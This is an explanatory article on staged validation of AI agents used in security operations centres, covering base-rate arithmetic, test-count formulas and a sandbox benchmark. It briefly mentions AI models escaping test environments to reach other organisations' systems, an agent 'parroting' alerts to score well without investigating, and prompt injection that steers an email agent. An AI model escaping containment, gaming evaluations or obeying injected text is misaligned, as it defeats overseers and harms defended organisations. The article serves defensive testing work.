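# Staged validation of AI systems for security automation before critical use

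## What security automation is and why it is validated in stages

Security automation is software that detects, investigates, contains or repairs security problems with little or no human action. Simple forms, such as a rule that blocks an internet address after fifty failed logins, are old. Newer forms run on AI models, mostly large language models (LLMs), which can read logs, choose what to look up next and issue commands. No written rule specifies what such a system will do with a given alert, so its owner has to find out by testing.

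Staged validation organises those tests into a sequence. The system starts in an isolated test environment, moves on to live data without any power to act, and then receives authority a little at a time. Before each move to the next stage, it must pass a gate, a condition that the organisation sets in advance. The aim is to find failures while they can still do little harm.

### From alert to closure

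Most of this software is used in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems and handles security alerts. Sensors on computers and networks record logins, file changes and connections. Detection rules scan these records and raise an alert when something matches a suspicious pattern, and a central log system lets analysts search the surrounding records. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 publications, describes the usual division of labour. Tier 1 analysts triage alerts by deciding whether each one shows a real attack or harmless activity. They close the harmless ones and pass the rest to tier 2 for investigation. Tier 3 hunts for threats that raised no alert and does the forensic work. If the attack is real, the team contains it by isolating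 machines, blocking addresses or revoking access, then repairs the damage and closes the case.

Nearly all alerts turn out to be harmless. According to Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, this is because engineers tune detection rules for broad coverage, and many rules fire correctly on behaviour that looks suspicious but is legitimate in that organisation. For example, an administrator's nightly network scan resembles an intruder's. In one large SOC that Ndichu and colleagues cite, only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack. Teams also receive more alerts than they can read. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) cites a global study in which SOC teams faced 4,484 alerts a day and ignored 67% of them.

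A hypothetical water utility's SOC receives 10,000 alerts a week, of which 100 are real attacks. Its prevalence, the share of alerts that are real attacks, is 1%. The utility wants to install an agent, an AI model that chooses its own steps towards a goal and is connected to tools such as log searches or machine isolation. At first the agent may close alerts. Later, if the utility comes to trust it, it may also isolate machines. The utility can learn very little from a vendor's high accuracy figure, because a program that closed all 10,000 alerts unread would be right 99% of the time and miss every attack.

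### Where AI now acts

The US Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit body, describes current practice in *AI and Cybersecurity*, a technology assessment published on 20 November 2026. Defenders have used some kinds of AI for decades. They now also use generative AI to search source code for vulnerabilities, comb through large amounts of network information, and run system scans that account for newly known weaknesses.

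Within the SOC, AI is used most for triage. An agent receives one alert, searches the logs for what else happened on the same machine or account, and dismisses the alert or escalates it to a person. In May, officials at CISA, the US civilian cyber defence agency, said AI automation had brought the agency its largest gains in its own security operations by speeding up triage (CyberScoop, 2026). Investigation follows the same pattern over more steps. For containment, commercial response platforms already connect AI triage to prepared procedures. They close the alert, escalate it or contain the threat, depending on the system's confidence. A US National Academies publication describes how AI could join patching, the remaining area, with vulnerability discovery, detection and incident response in one continuous process.

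### Authority, reversibility and critical use

The risk of using a security agent depends on what it may do without human approval, so two utilities could face very different risks from the same agent. A system that only advises writes a summary or a recommendation, and an analyst decides what to do. Another system may prepare an action, such as isolating a laptop, and carry it out once a person approves. A system that acts alone needs no approval, and people learn of a mistake only from its effects.

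Researchers have also used finer scales. Mohsin and colleagues use five levels, from manual to fully autonomous, while *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) adapts the six levels of driving automation and places most tools of mid-2025 in the middle. For testing, the coarser division is mostly sufficient because it determines who can catch an error. Approval is a weaker safeguard than it looks, because an analyst who has approved two hundred sensible requests in a row may not read the next one closely.

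Authority applies to individual actions rather than to a whole product. The utility's agent could close routine alerts alone, ask before it isolates an office laptop, and only advise on the computers that run the pumps. *PocketAgents* (2026) describes software with this kind of division, in which agents investigate and write structured reports, while separate data files limit which actions a report may request. Someone still has to decide which suspicious behaviour, once recognised, justifies an action.

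That decision depends largely on whether people can undo the action. An operator can reconnect an isolated machine in minutes, for example, but can't restore a deleted log that has no copy. In May 2026 six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. It advises organisations to rate each action by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to require human approval where an error would have serious consequences, as with system resets or the deletion of important records.

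Some actions are harder to reverse than they appear. Reopening a closed alert takes one click, but Tsegai and colleagues point out that a closed alert may receive no further review. If nobody looks at it again, it stays closed and the intruder carries on. Isolating a computer is also easy to reverse, but reconnecting a treatment plant's control computer does not undo the hours the plant ran without it.

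A use is critical when a failure would do serious damage and people could not correct it in time. Isolating an office laptop is a nuisance, but isolating the computer that controls chlorine dosing is dangerous. GAO lists water among the essential services that attackers threaten. One of its policy options for "consequential" functions would require human authorisation for consequential actions that an AI system initiates. Another would keep autonomous, nondeterministic AI (systems that may give different outputs for identical inputs) out of such functions until it is certified. GAO presents these options to policymakers without recommending any one of them.

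### How such systems fail

A miss is a real attack that the system dismisses or fails to detect. A false alarm is harmless activity that it treats as an attack. A harmful action is one that itself causes damage, such as isolating a healthy machine or installing a faulty patch.

Reducing misses tends to increase false alarms. An agent that escalated every alert would never miss an attack that had raised one, but it would save no work. The two errors also differ in the harm they do. Chen, Long and Wang (2026), who present *REFINE*, a system that closes false alarms, note that a harmless alert left open waits in a queue, whereas a missed threat may leave an intrusion running.

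Tsegai and colleagues showed how large the miss rate can be. They replayed a recorded four-day attack scenario and gave agents 1,247 alerts from it, 225 of them attack-related. Each of five common agent designs missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts. A sixth design, in which one agent proposes a decision, another challenges it and a judge demands stronger evidence for closing an alert than for escalating it, missed 3.1%. It also sent more alerts to people, 18.4% against 8.5–14.0% for the others. At the utility, those miss rates would mean some 40 missed attacks a week with the common designs and about 3 with the sixth. The rates may well not carry over, since 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from only two kinds of web scanning. But all six designs ran on the same underlying model, so buyers cannot judge a product's reliability from the name of its model alone. The utility has to test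 the whole system in the configuration it means to use.

Harmful actions need separate tests because good detection does not prevent them. An agent that correctly identifies an infected machine can still cause an outage by isolating it, if the machine runs a pump. An agent can also do its assigned job correctly and take a destructive action as well. The six agencies give the example of an update agent with broad write access. A malicious insider asks it to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both because its permissions allow it.

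### Why ordinary testing falls short

Unlike most software, security software has to read input written partly by an opponent. Attackers choose the file names, web requests and email text that end up in alerts and logs, and an LLM reads that text along with its instructions. This makes prompt injection possible, in which an attacker hides instructions in the data an AI model reads in order to change what it does. A phishing email, for example, might carry text meant to persuade an email-monitoring agent to download malware. Attackers also run their own tests. GAO describes a case from June 2026 in which an attacker had several AI agents try malicious code against different security products and report which techniques escaped detection. A pass rate on last year's attacks therefore measures an agent against attackers who had no reason to study it, and they will have a reason once it guards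 something valuable.

The other difficulty is that the conditions being tested change. Chen and colleagues fitted their system to 100 alerts in each of four scenarios from a company's SOC, then tried it on 150 later alerts in each. It caught every threat in the earlier alerts. On the later ones it did so again in three scenarios, but caught only 80.7% in the fourth. The method accepts only versions that miss nothing on the earlier alerts, so some of the drop may be due to overfitting rather than changed conditions. Either way, the buyer has a system that performs worse on later alerts. The correct response to an alert can also change, since an address that once signalled a threat becomes harmless after the firewall blocks it. Suppliers also replace their models with new versions, which earlier tests did not cover.

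The six agencies write in their guidance that reliable validation of agents is "nearly impossible" because the results of existing evaluations can shift with small changes of wording and the evaluations only partly capture real conditions. GAO likewise found no widely accepted criteria for judging what generative AI can do in attack or defence. Staging partly addresses these problems by limiting the damage an undiscovered fault can do while evidence builds up, and by putting the system through tests with different weaknesses. It does not make any single test reliable, and a rare fault could still go undetected in all of them.

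### The stages in order

| Stage | What happens | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | The organisation sets limits for each kind of failure and works out how many tests it needs | What would count as good enough, and what evidence would show it? |
| Sandbox | Testers stage or replay attacks, and try out patches and containment actions, in an environment separated from live systems | Does the system get cases right when the testers already know the answer, and do its actions work without breaking anything? |
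| Pilot | The system processes live data and records what it would do, without acting (shadow running) | Does it do as well on this organisation's own alerts? |
| Wider authority | The organisation lets it act, on a few kinds of case at first | Does it remain safe when its decisions take effect? |
| Red team | Testers attack the system as a real adversary would | Can someone who is trying make it fail? |
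| Certificate | An assessor issues a dated statement that a named version and configuration met named requirements | What exactly passed, and does the result still hold? |
| Audit | An independent party checks the evidence behind the certificate | Does the evidence exist, is it sound, and does it support the certificate? |

Red teams work both before and after release, so their row overlaps with the ones above. The other stages are ordered by what each setting can supply. In a sandbox, testers stage the attacks themselves, so they have ground truth, the verified correct answers against which they grade results. But staged attacks are tidier than real ones, and a sandbox lacks the odd habits of a particular company's staff. Live data includes real attacks and those habits, but at first nobody knows which of the 10,000 alerts are the 100 attacks. A failure in the sandbox takes up only the testers'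 time, so it makes sense to catch failures there first.

### What the agencies advise

The six agencies tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Within those limits, they recommend deploying agents in phases and evaluating them continuously to decide when to extend an agent's scope and when to take authority back.

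Two months later, on 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, returned to the subject after an incident at OpenAI. During a test of maximum cyber capability, with the usual safeguards deliberately turned off, OpenAI's models had left their test environment, partly through a previously unknown software flaw, and reached the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. The directorate expects that agents could become a powerful "force multiplier" for defenders, but it advised starting with clearly defined, lower-risk uses and widening autonomy only as confidence and assurance measures mature.

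A strict reading of the May advice would keep the utility's agent away from anything that matters, perhaps even from closing alerts on its own. If the agent wrongly closes an alert, an attack on the water utility can go unnoticed. The July advice describes a way forward but does not specify how much assurance is enough. Ndichu and colleagues, whose literature search ran to the spring of 2026, judged that the evidence did not yet support full autonomy in security-critical work, and only a small part of the research they reviewed came from working SOCs. The utility therefore cannot rely on the literature for confidence in its agent. Until its own tests justify more autonomy, it can let the agent recommend closures, leave the decisions to analysts, and block the agent from carrying out isolation.

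## Deciding what must be shown, and how many tests that takes

### Actions, harm and conditions of use

Staged validation starts with a list of every action the system can take. The team draws up the list from the system's permissions, because an agent can issue any command its account allows, including commands the vendor's brochure doesn't mention. The utility's agent can search logs, close an alert, escalate it to an analyst and isolate a computer. Its account also lets it delete log files, which nobody wants it to do. The easiest remedy is to remove that permission before testing starts.

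For each remaining action, the team records what happens if the agent takes it wrongly and how long people would need to fix the result. One command may need several entries, because the harm from isolating a computer depends on the computer.

The tolerated failure rate depends on how much harm a failure would cause. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain that safety engineers would ideally model the risk of the whole plant and derive the computer's tolerated failure rate from that model. The utility's managers might accept one missed attack a week out of 100, which gives a tolerated miss rate of 1%. They could also base the rate on how well people do the job now. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of robotic surgery, where even a moderately dependable robot would often reduce the risk because surgeons make many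 errors.

A failure rate also needs a unit. Failures per alert suit triage, because each alert requires a separate decision. Failures per hour suit a system that controls something continuously.

Finally, the team states the conditions of use, since a measured rate holds only for the system and setting that produced it. For self-driving cars, Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, count results within narrowly defined conditions, such as one software version at a signalled urban junction, on a dry day, between 10 and 15 metres per second. The utility would specify the model version, the agent's instructions and tools, the log sources, the kinds of alert and the weekly volume. Alerts outside those conditions go to a person.

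### What a false-alarm rate means when attacks are rare

The team cannot set a sensible limit on false alarms without knowing the prevalence. Axelsson explained why with a medical example in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). A test gives the right answer for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because healthy people are so common that false positives far outnumber true ones. Overlooking how rare the disease is is called the base-rate fallacy.

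The same calculation, an application of Bayes' theorem, works for alerts. The detection rate is the share of attacks that the system escalates, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless alerts that it escalates. Then:

share of escalations that are real = (prevalence × detection rate) / (prevalence × detection rate + (1 − prevalence) × false-alarm rate)

Suppose the utility's agent escalates 97.1% of real attacks and 26.6% of harmless alerts, the rates that *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) reports for an agent on staged cloud incidents. In a week with 100 real attacks and 9,900 harmless alerts, it escalates 97 of the attacks and about 2,640 of the harmless alerts, so only about 3.5% of its escalations are real. With the same rates, 84% of the escalations in the benchmark were real, because about 60% of its cases were attacks, compared with 1% of the utility's alerts.

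Better detection would hardly help, because even if the agent caught all 100 attacks, the share of escalations that were real would rise only to 3.7%. For half of the escalations to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall below 1%. Axelsson found the same pattern in a more extreme setting, a small computer installation with two intrusions a day among a million log records. Even with perfect detection, the false-alarm rate had to be about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of the alarms to be real.

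Whether 3.5% is acceptable depends on what an escalation triggers. Axelsson cites studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants, which suggest that most people stop trusting an alarm when half of its warnings are false. No such experiments existed for intrusion detection at the time, and the comparison may be too harsh here. The utility's analysts already work through a queue in which 1% of the alerts are real, so the agent would cut their reading by almost three-quarters and raise the share of real alerts to 3.5%. But if every escalation also isolated a computer, the agent would cause about 2,640 needless isolations a week.

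The agent would close about 7,260 alerts a week, including three attacks, so 99.96% of its closures would be correct. That figure is high mostly because attacks are so rare, so the utility should set its limit on the share of attacks missed and ignore the share of closures that are correct. It also has to count misses and false alarms separately. Salako and Muhammad show that logs which record that a failure occurred, but not what type it was, can lead assessors to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they try to use the data cautiously.

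### From a tolerated rate to a number of tests

Suppose the agent misses a proportion *p* of attacks. It handles one test attack correctly with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent attacks in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1%, a run of 100 clean tests is quite likely, at 37%, so such a run proves little. The utility wants a run so long that an agent with an unacceptable miss rate would rarely get through it. With "rarely" set at 5%, the condition is (1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, and taking logarithms gives:

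n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), rounded up

| Miss rate to rule out | Clean tests | Misses at that rate, with 100 attacks a week | Time for that many real attacks to arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | One a week | 3 weeks |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | One in ten weeks | 30 weeks |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | One in about two years | Nearly 6 years |

For small rates, the number of tests needed is about 3/*p*, so showing a rate ten times lower takes ten times as many tests. At 99% confidence, the number is about 4.6/*p*. Only attacks count towards these totals, because the agent cannot miss an attack when the alert is harmless. Testing a limit on false alarms requires harmless cases, and the utility receives 29,956 of them in about three weeks.

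"95% confidence" here means that if the true miss rate were 1% or higher, at most 5% of such test runs would have no misses. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that this particular agent is good enough. That probability would also depend on how likely the agent was to be good enough before the tests.

A rule that allows no failures also rejects some good systems. An agent with a true miss rate of 0.1%, ten times better than required, would still fail a 299-case test about 26% of the time. The team can allow one failure if it runs more tests. The chance of at most one miss in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹, and at a miss rate of 1% this falls to 5% when *n* reaches 473. The same agent would fail this longer test about 8% of the time. Allowing two failures takes 628 tests.

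### Putting the gates in writing

The utility can now turn its list of actions into gates. The percentages below are its own choices and follow no published standard.

| Action | Harm if wrong | Tolerated rate | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close an alert | An intrusion continues, and probably nobody looks again | Under 1% of attacks closed | 473 attacks, at most 1 closed |
| Escalate an alert | An analyst loses some minutes | Under 5% of harmless alerts escalated | 1,000 harmless alerts, at most 38 escalated |
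| Isolate an office laptop | An employee cannot work until someone reconnects it | Under 0.1% of harmless alerts lead to isolation | 2,995 harmless alerts, no isolation |
| Isolate a pump or dosing computer | The plant loses a control computer | None | No permission, and testers confirm that the system refuses every such command |

The first two gates belong together because an agent could pass the first alone by escalating every alert, or the second alone by closing every alert. The second gate limits the false-alarm rate to 5%, so an agent with a rate of 26.6% would fail it. At the 5% limit, analysts would see about 495 false escalations and 99 real ones a week, so about one in six would be real. With 9,900 harmless alerts a week, the third limit still permits about ten needless isolations.

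The written gate also has to specify who grades the results, where the cases come from, and whether a timeout or an unfinished investigation counts as a failure, because people would otherwise argue about these afterwards. It has to fix the number of attempts as well. A team might plan 299 tests, see one miss, and then decide to continue to 473 under the one-failure rule. Each rule alone passes an agent with a 1% miss rate no more than 5% of the time, but switching between them raises the chance to about 7.6%. If a vendor may resubmit the same agent for ten fresh sets of 299 cases, the agent has about a 40% chance of passing at least once.

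### Independent tests and representative cases

The formula assumes that tests are independent, which can easily stop being true when testers produce cases in bulk. Suppose they write 30 attack scripts and make ten versions of each, with different machine names and times. If the agent always handles all ten versions of a script alike, the 300 results give no more information than 30 independent tests. Even if the agent passes them all, the results support only the claim that its miss rate is below about 9.5%. Most real test sets fall between this extreme and full independence. Running the same case ten times has the same weakness, although it shows whether the agent's answers vary.

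Memory is another source of dependence. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015), a guide to applying such formulas, requires software to start each test from a known initial state. If the software carries information from one input to the next, the whole sequence up to the next reset counts as a single test. On a strict reading, an agent that keeps notes on earlier alerts and clears them every night would complete one test a day. It would be far easier to test if it started each alert without notes.

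Even a small doubt about whether tests are independent can matter. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, calculated what an assessor may conclude when the tests might influence one another. In some of their cases, a long run without failures eventually lowered confidence in the system, and a run with a few failures gave more confidence than a perfect one. This can happen because an unbroken run of passes may come from a reliable system or from tests so alike that one pass nearly guarantees the next. Scattered failures make the second explanation less likely.

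The test cases must also resemble real use and occur in the same proportions. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the mix of inputs be identical in testing and in use, and they give an example of why a near match is not enough. In some critical software, a particular combination of inputs switches on a hidden maintenance mode, and the software stops doing its job. A flawless test record without that combination can still mislead a buyer whose installation occasionally produces it. They also describe software whose developer assured the assessors that it did not depend on satellite positioning signals. When the assessors switched on a jammer, the software soon stopped working properly.

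This condition is harder to meet in security because attackers adapt to the system they face. Even a representative sample of past attacks cannot show how the agent will respond to an opponent who tries again after each failure, so validation needs red-team tests with repeated attempts.

Averages can also hide a weakness. If one kind of attack makes up 1% of the total and the agent misses every instance, those misses add only one percentage point to the overall miss rate. A utility that is especially worried about attacks on its plant network needs a separate gate for them, with 299 clean cases. Ten such gates would take almost 3,000 cases.

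Graders have to notice every failure, which is difficult when the agent acts, because the action changes what happens next. Salako and Muhammad point out that a safe outcome after a car brakes does not show that braking was necessary. Similarly, a quiet network after the agent isolates a laptop does not show that the laptop was infected. Someone has to work out from the records what would have happened if the agent had not acted.

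### Failures too rare to test for

Some failures are so serious that a tolerated rate of one in 10,000 is far too high. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli worked out what it would take to test for them. Aircraft software might be required to have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A single copy that just met this standard would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running side by side, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years to appear.

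They allowed that a system may be testable if it rarely receives inputs in service but can process them quickly in a laboratory, because years of use then fit into a short test. With one input a month and a tenth of a second per test, the million years of use could be tested in 16 days. But they warned that slower systems usually also take longer to process each input, and that checking an answer may take longer than producing it.

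Security agents fit the exception only in part. Suppose the utility is considering letting its agent isolate any computer, and would accept one wrongful isolation of the dosing computer in 100 years. At 10,000 alerts a week, that is one in 52 million alerts, and the formula requires about 156 million tests without a failure. If each test took a minute, a thousand copies of the agent could finish in under four months. But the utility would still need 156 million independent, realistic cases and a grading method that almost never missed a failure.

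In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) write that faster computers have made very long simulated tests practical, and that doubt has shifted to the test equipment and the grading method.

Repairing faults as they appear does not remove the difficulty. In their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini tracked a command-and-control system through 130 failures, with a repair after each. Between the 40th and the 130th, the estimated average time to the next failure rose from 289 to 1,054, less than fourfold, while the total running time rose almost twelvefold. Frequent faults show up early, so later repairs remove rarer ones and bring less improvement. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so if the utility changes its agent after a miss, it has to restart the count with new cases.

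Butler and Finelli were equally sceptical about having several programs check one another. Two checkers that each miss one attack in 100 would together miss one in 10,000 if their errors were independent. But Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 separately written versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together much more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini give one reason, which is that some inputs are difficult for everybody. Two AI models that read the same misleading log could well make the same mistake, so the utility would have to test the pair together rather than multiply their miss rates.

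### Evidence and design beyond the tests

Assessors usually know something about a system before they test it. They may know how the supplier's earlier products performed, or have analysed parts of the design. With Bayesian statistics, they can combine this knowledge with test results by stating a belief about the failure rate before testing and updating it as results come in. But when tests show no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on that initial belief, and few people can honestly specify a probability for every possible failure rate.

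Conservative Bayesian inference asks them for less. In the version by Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, the assessor names an ambitious design goal ε and a confidence θ that the system already meets it. The method then takes the least favourable belief consistent with those two numbers. If the system meets the goal, it only just meets it. If it does not, its failure rate lies barely above the tolerated limit *p*, where tests are least likely to expose it. After *n* clean tests, the assessor may claim at least this much confidence that the system is within the limit:

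confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Suppose the utility's limit is 1% and the goal is 0.1%. An assessor who is 90% sure beforehand that the agent meets the goal needs 83 clean tests to reach 95% confidence. One who is 50% sure needs 326, and one who is 10% sure needs 569. The plain formula gives 299 regardless of prior belief, although its 95% means something different. Zhao and colleagues found the same spread for self-driving cars. To show that a car is as safe as a human driver, the plain method requires 275 million miles without a fatality, while theirs requires 69 million if prior confidence is strong and 476 million if it is weak.

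The method is cautious only about the claim it was worked out for. Salako and Muhammad (2025) stress in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that a different claim has a different worst case. "The miss rate is below 1%" and "the agent will miss nothing in the next 100 attacks" therefore need separate calculations. The second claim is also much stronger, because an agent with a miss rate of exactly 1% has a 63% chance of missing at least one attack in 100.

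Prior confidence needs its own evidence, and Littlewood and Strigini doubted that much was available. If an assessor knew nothing about a development method beforehand and all ten of its products have succeeded, the probability that the next one succeeds is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance of failure. This assumes that the new product resembles the old ones. Confidence in one version also transfers imperfectly to the next. In a worked example by Zhao and colleagues, a car has driven 69 million miles without a fatality and then receives new software. Assessors who are 99% sure that the new version is at least as safe need another 19 million miles, and those who are 80% sure need 170 million. An agent whose supplier replaces the underlying model every few months would have little operating history to support confidence in it.

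It is more dependable to design the system so that nobody has to demonstrate a tiny failure rate for its complex part. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidelines for the British nuclear industry under which assessors never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Any further reliability has to come from separate safety mechanisms. At the utility, a short rule outside the agent can block any command to isolate a computer on a fixed list. If the list has 40 computers and the agent has three ways to isolate a machine, testers can try all 120 combinations, so the result needs no confidence level. They still have to check that the list is complete, that the agent cannot edit it and that it has no other way to isolate a machine. A second rule could stop the agent after five isolations in an hour, which would limit the damage from an unforeseen fault.

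Simple safeguards of this kind also provide the best grounds for prior confidence, because engineers can inspect and verify them in a way they cannot yet verify a language model. But they do little about missed attacks. A rule can stop the agent from isolating a pump computer, but no comparable rule can recognise an attack the agent has dismissed. For misses, the utility depends on test cases and on people who recheck some of what the agent closed. In their 2011 paper, Littlewood and Strigini reject a single numerical limit for all software, because what an assessor can show depends on the system and the evidence available. For the utility's agent, a few hundred good test cases could show a miss rate below 1%, but probably not one below 0.01%.

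## Testing detection and investigation in a sandbox

The utility's gates require hundreds of attacks and harmless alerts whose right answers are already known. Live alerts don't come with known answers, so the first cases have to come from a sandbox.

Begimher and colleagues at Amazon Web Services published SIR-Bench in April 2026 to test an agent that investigates security alerts. This set of staged cloud incidents supplied the error rates for the earlier false-alarm calculation.

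### Building the cases

The team reduced records of incidents that Amazon's responders had handled to 129 anonymised patterns. Each pattern describes the steps of an attack, the systems involved and the traces left in the logs. The cases cover password guessing, unauthorised access, malicious files and misconfiguration, such as storage left open to the public. Unauthorised access makes up 37.5% of them, which matches its share of real past incidents.

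A program named Once Upon A Threat turns a pattern into a test. It sets up machines, storage, user accounts and permissions like those in the original incident, then carries out the attack from a separate cloud account, as an outsider would. Amazon's ordinary logging service, CloudTrail, records the activity, so the logs come from real actions and avoid the inconsistencies that arise when people write log entries by hand. The steps of the attack keep their original order but run faster. If the original intruder waited three weeks between stealing a key and using it, the agent doesn't have to search three weeks of logs to connect the two events.

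Harmless cases take as much care, because they have to look suspicious enough to raise an alert. In SIR-Bench they include administrators' work that resembles an attack, storage that is public on purpose, automated software releases and access by partner companies. If a source incident was a false alarm, the team could also rebuild its environment and replay real attack steps in it. The utility could likewise stage its administrator's nightly network scan twice, once as routine maintenance and once as the work of an intruder who has taken over the administrator's account, so that an agent could not pass by treating all scans alike.

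Begimher and colleagues expanded 129 patterns into 794 cases by having a language model write variations with different names, regions and times, and sometimes a different technique for the same purpose. Security engineers reviewed every variation and rejected about 15%. The final set has 475 attacks and 319 harmless cases.

In July 2026, about a week after OpenAI disclosed its incident, Anthropic reported that its own models had also left test environments and reached other organisations' systems (ABC News, *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations*, 2026). Testers therefore need to check the sandbox itself before they run an agent in it.

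### Labelling the ground truth

The ground truth for a SIR-Bench case includes the verdict and a list of facts that a thorough investigation should uncover. The list marks the facts that go beyond the alert and identifies the log entries that prove the facts. The program drafts this list by matching its own actions to the logs. Engineers then add conclusions that require inference. For example, an intruder who creates a user account and then an access key for it has probably arranged a way back in. The engineers also delete any fact that nobody could establish from the available logs.

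Five engineers with three to eight years of experience labelled the cases. For each case, one engineer assigned the labels, a second reviewed them, and the two discussed any disagreements, which arose in about 8% of cases. Their verdicts agreed 94.2% of the time. Of the deeper findings that either engineer listed, 81.3% were on both lists.

Labelling errors matter most when a gate is strict. To pass the utility's first gate, the agent can close at most one of the 473 attacks, so a good agent could fail for correctly closing two harmless cases that were mislabelled as attacks. Rechecking only the cases the agent got wrong can only raise its score, so testers should also recheck a random sample of the cases it got right.

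### Running the agent and reading the score

Begimher and colleagues ran their agent ten times over two weeks, because a language model may investigate the same case differently each time. On average it missed 14 of the 475 attacks, or 2.9%, and escalated 85 of the 319 harmless cases, or 26.6%. The standard deviation between runs was one to three percentage points across their measures, which is large relative to a miss rate of 2.9%.

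Fixed settings do not remove this variation. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) ran two models three times on every task with settings meant to make the output repeatable, and the scores still differed. The models chose different commands for similar questions, and one wrong command could change the final answer. Testers should therefore keep the result of every run, to help tell whether an agent has a blind spot, such as an attack it misses in ten runs out of ten, or works unreliably and misses the attack in only three. These problems need different fixes.

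The miss rate of 2.9% is also only an estimate from a sample. With *p* as the observed rate, *n* as the number of attacks and *z* = 1.96, the Wilson formula gives a 95% interval for the true rate:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For 14 misses in 475, the interval runs from about 1.8% to 4.9%. At the utility, that would mean two to five missed attacks a week. The whole interval is above the utility's limit of 1%, so on these figures the agent would fail the first gate as well as the second.

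Human analysts may do no better. Begimher and colleagues estimate that tier 2 analysts detect 85–90% of attacks and dismiss 70–80% of harmless alerts, but those figures come from operational data, and the analysts did not work through the same cases. If the utility wants a system as good as its own staff, it should give the staff some of the sandbox cases without telling them which are attacks.

A combined score can hide a serious weakness. Begimher and colleagues combine detection and the dismissal of harmless cases into one score, with detection weighted nine times as heavily. In the malicious-files category, the agent scored 0.891 out of 1 even though it escalated just over half of the harmless cases. The utility's separate gates for detection and dismissal would reveal this weakness.

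### How much the variants count

The interval of 1.8% to 4.9% is calculated as if the 475 attacks were independent tests, but many of them are versions of the same incident, like the ten versions of each attack script in the earlier example.

Survey statisticians handle the same difficulty when they interview several people in each household. If each pattern yields *m* attacks on average, and ρ measures how strongly the results within a pattern go together (0 for not at all, 1 for always alike), then:

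effective number of tests = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Assuming that all 129 patterns supplied attacks, *m* is about 3.7.

| How alike the results within a pattern are (ρ) | Effective number of attacks | 95% interval for the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated (0) | 475 | 1.8–4.9% |
| Partly alike (0.5) | 203 | 1.4–6.3% |
| Always alike (1) | 129 | 1.1–7.5% |

Begimher and colleagues do not report which patterns the 14 misses came from, so a reader cannot estimate ρ. All 14 could be versions of three or four incidents. If testers publish results by pattern, others can calculate the correct interval.

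Variants are still useful for testing whether an agent depends on superficial details, but they are a poor way to reach the 473 attacks that the utility's gate requires. If the utility has too few distinct incidents of its own, it will need incidents from other water companies or evidence from its live alerts.

### Grading the investigation as well as the verdict

An agent can reach the right verdict without investigating. If alerts about stolen cloud keys are usually real, it can escalate all of them, repeat each alert's text as its reasoning and score well. Begimher and colleagues call this alert parroting. To detect it, they count a finding as new only if it was absent from the alert, the agent had to query a tool to discover it, and it helps show whether an attack happened.

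By this measure the agent made 5.67 new findings per attack and recovered 41.9% of the findings that needed investigation. It usually gave the right verdict but missed more than half of what the engineers thought a thorough investigation would uncover. That might be enough for triage, but containment requires more, because a team that isolates one infected computer and never learns about a second has not stopped the attack.

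No agent could have recovered some of the missing findings, because CloudTrail records requests to cloud services but not the programs that run inside a machine. For malicious files, the agent recovered only 18.0% of the findings. The utility's sandbox should therefore supply the same log sources as the live system, since a test with fewer sources would understate what the agent can do and a test with more would overstate it.

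The grading also needs to be checked. SIR-Bench software compares the wording of the agent's report with each expected finding and counts a match if enough words appear in the same order. Begimher and colleagues first tried using a language model as the grader, but human graders often disagreed with it. They then chose the word-matching threshold that agreed most closely with human decisions, and reached 91.3% agreement. Word matching can still mistake a statement for its opposite, since "the intruder copied the files" and "the intruder never copied the files" share nearly all their words.

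### When developers test their own agent

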